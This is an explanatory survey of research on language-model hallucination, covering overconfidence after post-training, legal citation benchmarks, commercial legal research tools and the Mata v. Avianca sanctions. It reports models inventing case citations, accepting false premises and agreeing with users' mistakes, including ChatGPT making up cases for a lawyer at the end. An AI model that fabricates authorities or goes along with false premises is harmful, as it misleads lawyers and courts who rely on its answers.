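After post-training, the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of the increase came from the chat format of the prompts. In a separate test that gave the original and post-trained versions of three models the same plain prompts, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals.

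When the researchers sampled these confident errors ten more times, 68.4 percent came back identical in every sample. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the original models but only 0.51 on the post-trained ones. Post-training can't fully explain that drop, since Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 on models that were also post-trained. The results may differ because Huang, Li and colleagues concentrated their sampling on answers that were already highly confident and used a lower temperature, which makes samples vary less.

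These results partly support the conjecture of Yona and colleagues. In Mistral-7B, the final choice of words emerged only in about the last 15 percent of layers, whether a confident answer was right or wrong. The researchers found no earlier sign that an answer would be wrong, but they used only one method of reading the layers, and a trained probe might detect more.

The results also suggest that post-training causes part of the overconfidence, since the models were rarely near certain when they were wrong before it. Huang, Li and colleagues then changed the training of Mistral-7B to limit how far it could raise one answer above its alternatives. The model made up to 35 percent fewer confident errors than with the standard method and did no worse on their general reasoning tests. A better training method could therefore preserve some useful uncertainty. The original models' AUROC of 0.78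 is still within the range that Yona and colleagues consider too low.

### Checking with another model or a document

A second model can catch errors that the first one repeats, because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered wrongly in the same way every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent. Tan and colleagues had a second model process the first one's answer and added a probe of the second model's activity, which improved detection in all their tests of repeated errors. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

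The second model may help simply because it has learned a fact that the first has not, so its success doesn't show that the first model could recognize its own error. The second model also offers less protection when a fact is so obscure that neither model has learned it. In that case, the system needs an outside source.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests detectors for answers written from a supplied document. A separate model reads the answer, and a probe of that model's internal activity estimates whether the document supports the answer. This works even when the answering model's developer keeps its internal activity secret. The AUROC was 0.89 on the combined data and 0.86 when averaged across tasks. The combined figure is higher partly because error rates differed between models and tasks, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart when the data are combined.

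On another set of questions, the probes still scored between 0.84 and 0.94, so they transferred better than Vaddi and Vaddi's trivia and law probes. The cutoff for flagging an answer transferred less well, and a company would have to set it again for its own documents. The probes also measure only whether an answer is faithful to its source, so they would miss a wrong figure copied from a misprinted data sheet.

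## Case law recalled from memory

A legal citation is unusually easy to check because it points to one page of one volume. In the United States, lawyers cite an earlier court decision in a form such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, which collects the opinions of federal appeals courts. The passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767. The parentheses contain the court (the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit) and the year.

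Legal writing repeats this format constantly, so a model can learn it as reliably as it learns spelling. The numbers are much harder. Volume numbers rise with time, which makes 997 a sensible guess for 1993, but nothing about the dispute between Aves and Shah leads to page 762. A model that never learned the number can still write a reference with a believable volume, court and year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" from the Second Circuit in 1993. That page exists, but the case on it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

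### The first systematic measurement

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure how often models misstate case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked four models 14 kinds of question about them, without giving the models access to outside sources. When court records supplied the right answer, they counted any other answer as a hallucination but did not count abstentions. On those questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time.

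When asked to name any case that a given opinion cites, GPT-4 failed 83 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the court and the prompt. Across the tasks with recorded answers, all four models did best on cases from the Supreme Court and worst on those from the district courts, where most lawsuits begin. Among Supreme Court decisions, they did better on the most influential ones. This fits the expectation of Kalai and colleagues that models seldom err on facts that come up often.

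Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. GPT-4 gave a year 53 percent of the time, and Google's PaLM 2 always did. Llama 2 gave one only 3 percent of the time, but it also tended to deny that real cases existed.

### Asking for the cases that a court cited

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) covers more models and concentrates on citations. It tests 21 models, without access to search or documents, on 23,646 items built from 1,000 recent US court opinions. Language models wrote the questions from summaries of the opinions, and the answers came from the opinions themselves and their records.

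In one question, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger from a car that police searched without a warrant. The lawyer asks which cases support the claim that the search was illegal. The expected answer is the full list of more than a dozen cases that the real court cited.

The score for such a list is an F1, which rewards a model both for finding the court's cases and for not adding others. If the court cited *r* cases, the model lists *n*, and *m* of those match,

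F1 = 100 × 2*m*/(*n* + *r*)

If a court cited 20 cases and a model lists ten, only one of which the court cited, the model scores about 6.7. That is close to the best average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 6.80 for producing a list and 6.35 for completing one that already contained two to four of the court's cases. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored about 4 on both tasks. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 2 points more than a version with about a ninth as many parameters.

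Scores on the other three tasks were much higher. The last column of the table, calculated from the grading rules, shows the score a program could get by giving the same kind of response every time.

| Task | Items | Range of scores | Score for a fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the cases the court cited | 4,899 | 0.1–6.8 | 0 for abstaining |
| Complete a partial list | 4,899 | 0.8–6.4 | 0 for abstaining |
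| Find and correct an error in a citation | 5,474 | 41–76 | about 60 for "no error" |
| Name the case behind an anonymized story | 1,997 | 35–74 | 40 for any wrong case |
| Check whether a named case is the right one | 6,377 | 67–96 | about 60 for "yes" |

### Whether checking is really easier

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are far better at checking a citation than at producing one, but much of the gap in scores comes from the grading. A model that misses an error still gets 20 points out of 100, and one that raises a false alarm gets 40. If half the citations are correct, as the test's design implies, a program that always answered "no error" would score 60. Only SaulLM-54B scored higher, with 76. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 47, little more than the 40 a program would get by reporting an error every time and never correcting it.

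All 21 models scored above 60 when they checked a named case, but the question can contain the answer. One example describes what the Utah Supreme Court decided in *In the Matter of the Estate of Gordon Warren Womack* and asks whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas case about a hospital for the same principle. The right correction is the Womack case, so a model can answer correctly by comparing the two names, without remembering anything about either case. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored highest on this task, at 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.

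The task of naming a case from its facts has another flaw. A wrong case earns 40 points and a missing answer earns none, so the scoring rewards guessing even more than the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize do. Eighteen models scored between 34 and 44, which is about what they would get for naming a wrong case every time.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests checking more strictly. It uses the 5,314 test passages of CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from court opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits the description of its holding, the point of law the case decided. A model has to choose the right holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the right holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of the passages.

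The six generative models in the test still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, the old GPT-4o-mini did so most often, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81 percent of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a holding in only 30 percent of them. However, it also rejected 26 percent of the passages that did include the right holding, compared with 4 percent for Gemini.

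When Demir accepted Gemini's choice only if another probability model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all passages. But the share of passages that a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

### What the Misleading Answer Rate measures

Chen and colleagues also report a Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) for the three tasks that ask a model to produce cases. Among answers that score 40 or less, the MAR is the share that name a case or citation instead of abstaining. It was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for GPT-5-mini.

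The MAR is the share of low-scoring answers that name a case, so it does not measure how often a model misleads users across all its answers. Suppose one model gives 95 low-scoring answers to 100 questions and names a case in 90 of them. Its MAR is about 95 percent. A better model gives only ten low-scoring answers to the same questions but names a case in all ten, so its MAR is 100 percent, although it misled the user far less often.

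A list with no errors can also count as misleading. If the court cited 20 cases and a model names five of them and no others, its F1 is 40, which is low enough to qualify, although a lawyer would probably be pleased with the answer.

The prompts encouraged models to answer by telling them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues told three open-weight models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. The MAR fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral-7B. At most 0.1 percent of responses were correct, with or without the instruction. Coverage therefore fell, but selective risk stayed close to 100 percent. Even Llama still answered most of the questions, although abstaining would have lost it almost no correct answers.

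### Real cases that count as wrong

A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, so scores below 7 do not mean that models invented 93 percent of their citations. The question describes one client's problem in roughly 60 to 100 words, while the court's list includes every case cited anywhere in the opinion, perhaps on issues outside the question. Two good lawyers answering the same question would probably produce different lists.

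Chen and colleagues recognized this problem and had reviewers examine a sample of the unmatched citations. The reviewers sorted them into four groups: cases that did not exist or that nobody could verify, real cases with a wrong citation, real cases that did not help with the question, and real cases that might help but were missing from the court's list. The audit confirms that the distinction matters, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many citations fell into each group, so we cannot tell how many the models made up.

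The researchers also capped answers at 400 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps 20 full citations and little explanation. The limit may have hurt models that write out their reasoning first, because they could run out of tokens before listing a case.

A different way of counting gives much lower rates. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page. The rate was about 25 percent for early models, 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. They do not mention a search tool.

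These rates are compatible with the scores on LegalCiteBench because a model drafting a document can choose cases it has seen often, whereas LegalCiteBench requires the particular cases that one court chose. The drafting experiment also did not check whether the real cases supported the points they were cited for, so the true error rates may be higher.

LegalCiteBench includes none of the strongest models of 2026. Demir tested some newer ones, though mostly small and cheap versions. Given only a citation, without the surrounding passage, the best of them picked the case's holding from five options about 75% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so these models have learned a good deal of case law. But recognizing a holding on a short list is easier than recalling a volume and page number.

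### How complete the reference database is

Researchers need a list of real citations to identify invented ones, and *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how strongly the result depends on that list. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Software then checked every statute article the models cited against a citation graph, a database that links court decisions to the articles they cite, and counted any article missing from the graph as hallucinated.

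Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of the graph, both drawn from the same national register of court decisions about ten weeks apart.

| | Smaller graph | Larger graph |
|---|---|---|
| Citations recorded | about 467,000 | about 331 million |
| Measured hallucination rate, by model | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Highest-ranked model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova Pro |

The answers had not changed, so the whole difference came from the database. The change of leader means little, because the gaps between models were too small to be reliable with either graph. In the first version of the paper, Ovcharov presented the results from the smaller graph as evidence that models hallucinate.

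A simple model explains the gap. If a graph contains a random share *p* of all citations, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The smaller graph holds about 0.14 percent as many citations as the larger one. At that rate, an article with 1,000 citations has a 76 percent chance of appearing in the smaller graph, and one with 100 citations has a 13 percent chance. An incomplete database therefore makes a model look worst on rarely cited law, where Kalai and colleagues' theory also predicts real errors.

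Ovcharov checked both graphs against a separate register of legislation. The smaller graph had flagged 54 articles that a fifth system cited, and all 54 were real. The larger graph rejected only four citations across all the answers. Two were clearly invented, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. A third was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and the fourth may have been a repealed article.

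The experiment covers statutes in one country. Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law but did not test this. American data suggest that it is at least substantial. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 27,949 citations in them, 2,854 were missing from CourtListener, a large free database of court opinions. Treating every missing citation as invented would imply that the lawyers made up about a tenth of their citations.

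AI checkers can make the same mistake. The researchers gave several models search tools and had them look for false citations in excerpts from these briefs. The excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of these as false, while GPT-5, which looked for other sources more often, flagged 25 percent.

### Giving the model the text of the law

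In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) avoided this problem by having a person check the laws and precedents. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the Japanese bar exam under three conditions: the question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with both those samples and the text of the relevant statutes. A law school graduate then checked all 3,016 mentions of a law or precedent in the 189 essays. A mention counted as false if the law or precedent did not exist as named or if the essay misstated its content.

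| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

For OpenAI's o3, the share of false authorities fell by about 12 percentage points, 8 of them when the researchers added the statutes. These conditions were close to ideal, because a legally trained team member had picked the statutes with the help of published answers. A commercial research tool has to find the right documents itself.

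The statutes also didn't cover precedents, where the models were least accurate. Across all the essays, 66.9 percent of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8 percent of the laws, and the models received no precedents except any in the sample answers. Part of o3's improvement could even come from citing more statutes and fewer precedents once it had the statutes. That would lower its overall rate of false citations without making it more accurate on either.

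With the question alone, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of false authorities of the three models, but the law professors and other experts who marked the essays also gave it the lowest average, 16 out of 100. It mentioned only 103 authorities, compared with o3's 681. Supplying the statutes barely raised o3's mark, from 29.8 with the question alone to 30.5 with everything supplied. Judging by the markers' comments, one reason may be that the models often failed to apply even the right statutes to the facts of the case.

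## Legal research tools that look up their sources

Lawyers can also buy research tools that search for the relevant law before answering. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both released tools built on retrieval-augmented generation in late 2023.

### From a question to a cited answer

A search program first picks a few passages from a database of cases, statutes and commentary. Some programs match keywords. Others turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software then puts the question and the passages into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can copy the year from the court's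 record.

The right sources for most legal questions are harder to find, because a passage can closely resemble the question but come from the wrong state, or from a decision that a higher court has since reversed. A passage may also describe an argument that the court goes on to reject. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared the documents that three commercial tools fetched with the tools' answers, and found errors at every stage.

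Sometimes the search finds the wrong document. When the researchers asked LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the court's short order used the word "judge" nine times.

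The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described only an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant in the case.

Legal research tools can also state rules that no longer apply. Lexis+ AI described when California police may search a car for a driver's documents, using the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but that case overturned the rule.

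In other answers, the case is real and still valid but does not support the statement. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with both companies' AI tools. In the defender's example, an answer about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity cited a case that did not say what the answer claimed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check both whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding.

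Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinated answers. An answer can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply or is out of date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
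| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often fetched relevant documents but produced wrong conclusions from them. These explanations are likely but not certain, because the tools list the documents they fetch but do not show which passages the model received.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law but keeps the sentences that relied on them. If so, this safeguard against bad citations makes it harder to check the statements that are most likely to be false.

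### What the companies promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, said in a podcast interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

These promises depend on what "hallucination" means. In his full remark, printed in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Dahn went on to explain that his company rarely saw a made-up case name or statute. LexisNexis promises only that its links lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet that standard.

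### The first preregistered test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test in spring 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. The false-premise questions included a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

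The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Their own example shows how this works for the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
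| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the answers, and those labels matched the originals 85 percent of the time. In the table of results, "≈" marks approximate values. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

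| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | ≈21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | ≈44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | ≈20% | 62% | ≈17% | ≈46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low because it seldom gave a full answer. When it did, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

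All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it answered without looking up sources. That comparison slightly favors the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave a direct answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

Westlaw's higher hallucination rate is partly due to its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated.

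The questions were meant to be difficult, so the rates do not measure how often the tools err in everyday use. A difficult test was still fair, because Magesh and colleagues wanted to find out whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested.

### The dispute over which product was tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides, templates and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The study did not include Westlaw's main research tool, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that the company had ignored or refused three requests for access to that tool.

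In one of the study's examples, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly replied that she did not. LexisNexis used the first version of the study in its marketing, in a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which put the rate of accurate responses at more than three times that of its competitor's product.

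Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and LawNext reported the new results within weeks. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. The company had reasonably objected that the first test used the wrong product, but the new results did not support its claims.

Replying for Thomson Reuters, Dahn reported an accuracy of about 90 percent in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that customers rarely ask. This could explain some of the gap between 90 and 42 percent, but hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions. Dahn's reply did not include the company's test questions or answers, so outsiders cannot check the 90 percent figure or tell whether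 the graders counted a misused citation as an error.

LexisNexis also reported a much lower hallucination rate in its own analysis, but gave no figure. It told Legal Dive that "linked" means users can open the source, and that it could not validate citations without links. It added that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22, so their results do not cover the upgrade.

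### Tests of later products

Both companies have since released new assistants, LexisNexis' Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), which gives these dates, advises caution in applying the 2024 results to the new products. They still make mistakes. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel.

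Thomson Reuters now makes more modest claims. In *Beyond chatbots*, the company writes that CoCounsel "reduces hallucination risk". It also promotes a study by the testing company Vals.ai in which CoCounsel did better than other vendors' products on tasks such as summarizing documents. But a model asked to summarize a document already has the right source, so such tasks don't test whether it can find one.

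Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested features that both companies sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular unemployment insurance rule, and took the correct answers from a survey compiled by US Department of Labor attorneys. The team, which includes Ho, has an interest in the result because it compared the products with STARA, a research tool that some team members helped develop.

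| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool reported that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, but the provisions it cited cover related subjects and give no such power. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list of states that allow the deduction, although an Alabama statute does allow it. A lawyer who trusted the list would be misled about Alabama's law, even though an omission is not a hallucination.

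The design of the tools may have contributed to their errors. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the context that defined each question. Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent.

The government survey had gaps too. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real rules the attorneys had missed, and counting them as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores this way. On three questions they checked for every system, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. The products' true accuracy is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows, but few of Westlaw's apparent errors seem to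 come from gaps in the survey.

STARA also presented superseded rules as current. When asked how Michigan calculates benefits, it gave a method that applies only to claims from before October 2000. The old rule is still in the state's code, so a search program can find it as easily as the current one.

### Counting claims and counting answers

Outsiders cannot change one part of a commercial tool to see what effect that part has. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analyzed eight systems with known parts. Each combines one of two search programs, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which compares meanings), with GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B or Mixtral-8x7B.

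In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), the systems answered 317 questions: 149 in English on the European Union's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them. For each question, the search program fetched ten passages of up to 600 tokens.

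Software then split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any fetched passage supported it. The claim-level rate is the share of each answer's claims that are hallucinated, averaged over the answers. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

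| System | Claims per GDPR answer | GDPR, claim level | GDPR, answer level | Civil code, claim level | Civil code, answer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
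| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated only 1.5 percent of its claims, yet 20.1 percent of its answers contained a hallucination. The difference comes from the length of the answers, which averaged about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5 percent chance of being hallucinated, the chance that an 18-claim answer contained at least one would be

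1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 = 0.24

The actual rate is a little lower, at 20.1 percent, partly because hallucinated claims tended to occur in the same answers. Of the 149 answers, 119 had no hallucinated claims, 15 had one, and 15 had between two and five.

E5 with GPT-4 had twice the claim-level rate but the same answer-level rate, because its answers were less than half as long. A lawyer who needs one fact might prefer the shorter answers, but a lawyer who will check every sentence gets more correct statements per error from the longer ones.

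GPT-5's hallucination rate also depended on the search program. On the GDPR, its answer-level rate was 36.2 percent with E5, which searches by meaning, and 20.1 percent with BM25, which searches by keyword. The passages that BM25 fetched supported about 86 percent of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65 percent for E5. Das and colleagues suggest that keyword search suits legal terminology, whereas a search by meaning can return passages on related but legally different subjects.

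The comparison between models is less reliable for the civil code. BM25 should retrieve the same passages whichever model writes the answer, but the retrieved passages supported about 65 percent of the reference claims in the tests of Llama and Mixtral and about 91 percent in the tests of GPT-5. Worse search results may therefore partly explain the two smaller models' high hallucination rates with BM25.

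### Unsupported claims and contradicted ones

Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates, which count only claims that contradict the law, because an unsupported claim may still be true. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the strict rates are 0.9 percent of claims and 10.7 percent of answers. For E5 with GPT-5, the answer-level rate falls from 36.2 to 5.3 percent under the strict count, which suggests that most of this system's hallucinated claims lacked support but did not contradict the law.

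The strict rates are much less reliable than the ordinary ones. On the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 has a strict answer-level rate of 16.6 percent, twice its ordinary rate of 8.3 percent. The strict rate could not be higher than the ordinary one if both used the same labels, because every contradicted claim should also count as hallucinated.

The software is also poor at recognizing contradictions. In a test on claims the legal expert had labelled, it found only one of seven contradictions in the GDPR material and raised about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it found 8 of 24 and raised 25 false alarms. It was better at recognizing supported claims, but still missed about a quarter of those on the GDPR, so some claims counted in the ordinary rates may have had support. No expert reviewed the claims the software flagged in the eight systems' answers.

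Like the probes that check an answer against a document, this measure misses errors copied from a source, such as an outdated rule. Magesh and colleagues would count those errors as hallucinations. The omission matters less for a test on two current legal texts than it would for a database of cases, but it is one reason not to compare the 1.5 percent figure with the 17 to 33 percent for commercial products.

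Das and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that models misinterpret relevant passages more often than they invent claims. The evidence for this is weak because the benchmark counts a claim as incorrect if it has support in a relevant passage but not in the reference answer. For GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval on the GDPR, 47.5 percent of claims fell into this category, and many are probably true details that the reference answer left out.

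### False premises, experts and citizens

Only 13 of the 317 questions have a false premise, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. One false premise is that the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated on all five of the civil code questions but on only one of the eight GDPR questions. BM25 with GPT-5 did not hallucinate on any of the 13. With so few questions, these results are weak evidence about false premises in general.

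Better evidence comes from 142 further questions that a legal expert wrote by hand, half on each law. Of the GDPR questions, 26 have false premises. Das and colleagues tested the six systems that do not use Mixtral. All six hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general research questions about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the civil code. For BM25 with GPT-5, the answer-level rates on the GDPR were 30.8 percent for false-premise questions and 15.6 percent for general research questions.

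In the test by Magesh and colleagues, the commercial tools did best on questions with false premises. The grading may partly explain this, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct on these questions.

The expert's questions also changed the ranking of the systems. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest answer-level rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3 percent, but reached 33.8 percent on the expert's, as high as E5 with Llama. E5 with GPT-4 did best on the expert's questions, with 4.2 percent on the GDPR and 8.5 percent on the civil code. Only Llama's generally poor results carried over clearly, although Das and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent. A law firm could not safely choose a system from the original benchmark alone.

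The original questions also represent three kinds of users: legal experts, civil officers and citizens. Seven of the eight systems hallucinated less often on citizens' questions than on experts' questions about the GDPR, and five did so on the civil code. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 23.1 percent of its answers to experts' questions on the GDPR and in none of its 20 answers to citizens' questions. For citizens, these figures mostly contradict Das and colleagues' conclusion that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging.

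This is probably because of what the questions are about. A typical citizen question is about the minimum age at which a child can consent to data processing, which the system can find in one article. A typical expert question is about the conditions under which a company may send personal data abroad without the usual safeguards. Real citizens did not write any of these questions, and theirs might be vaguer or more often rest on a false premise.

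## Fabricated citations in court filings

Courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings that contain material made up by AI, as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 order in which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers and their firm. The order describes the lawyers' prompts and quotes their testimony, so it shows how invented cases got past two experienced lawyers.

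### What happened in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the case because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

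Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced only in state courts, and his firm's account with Fastcase, a legal research service, gave him limited access to federal cases. He therefore tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT gave general background and stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit, but it cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases", and for "more cases". He worded these requests as though such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up.

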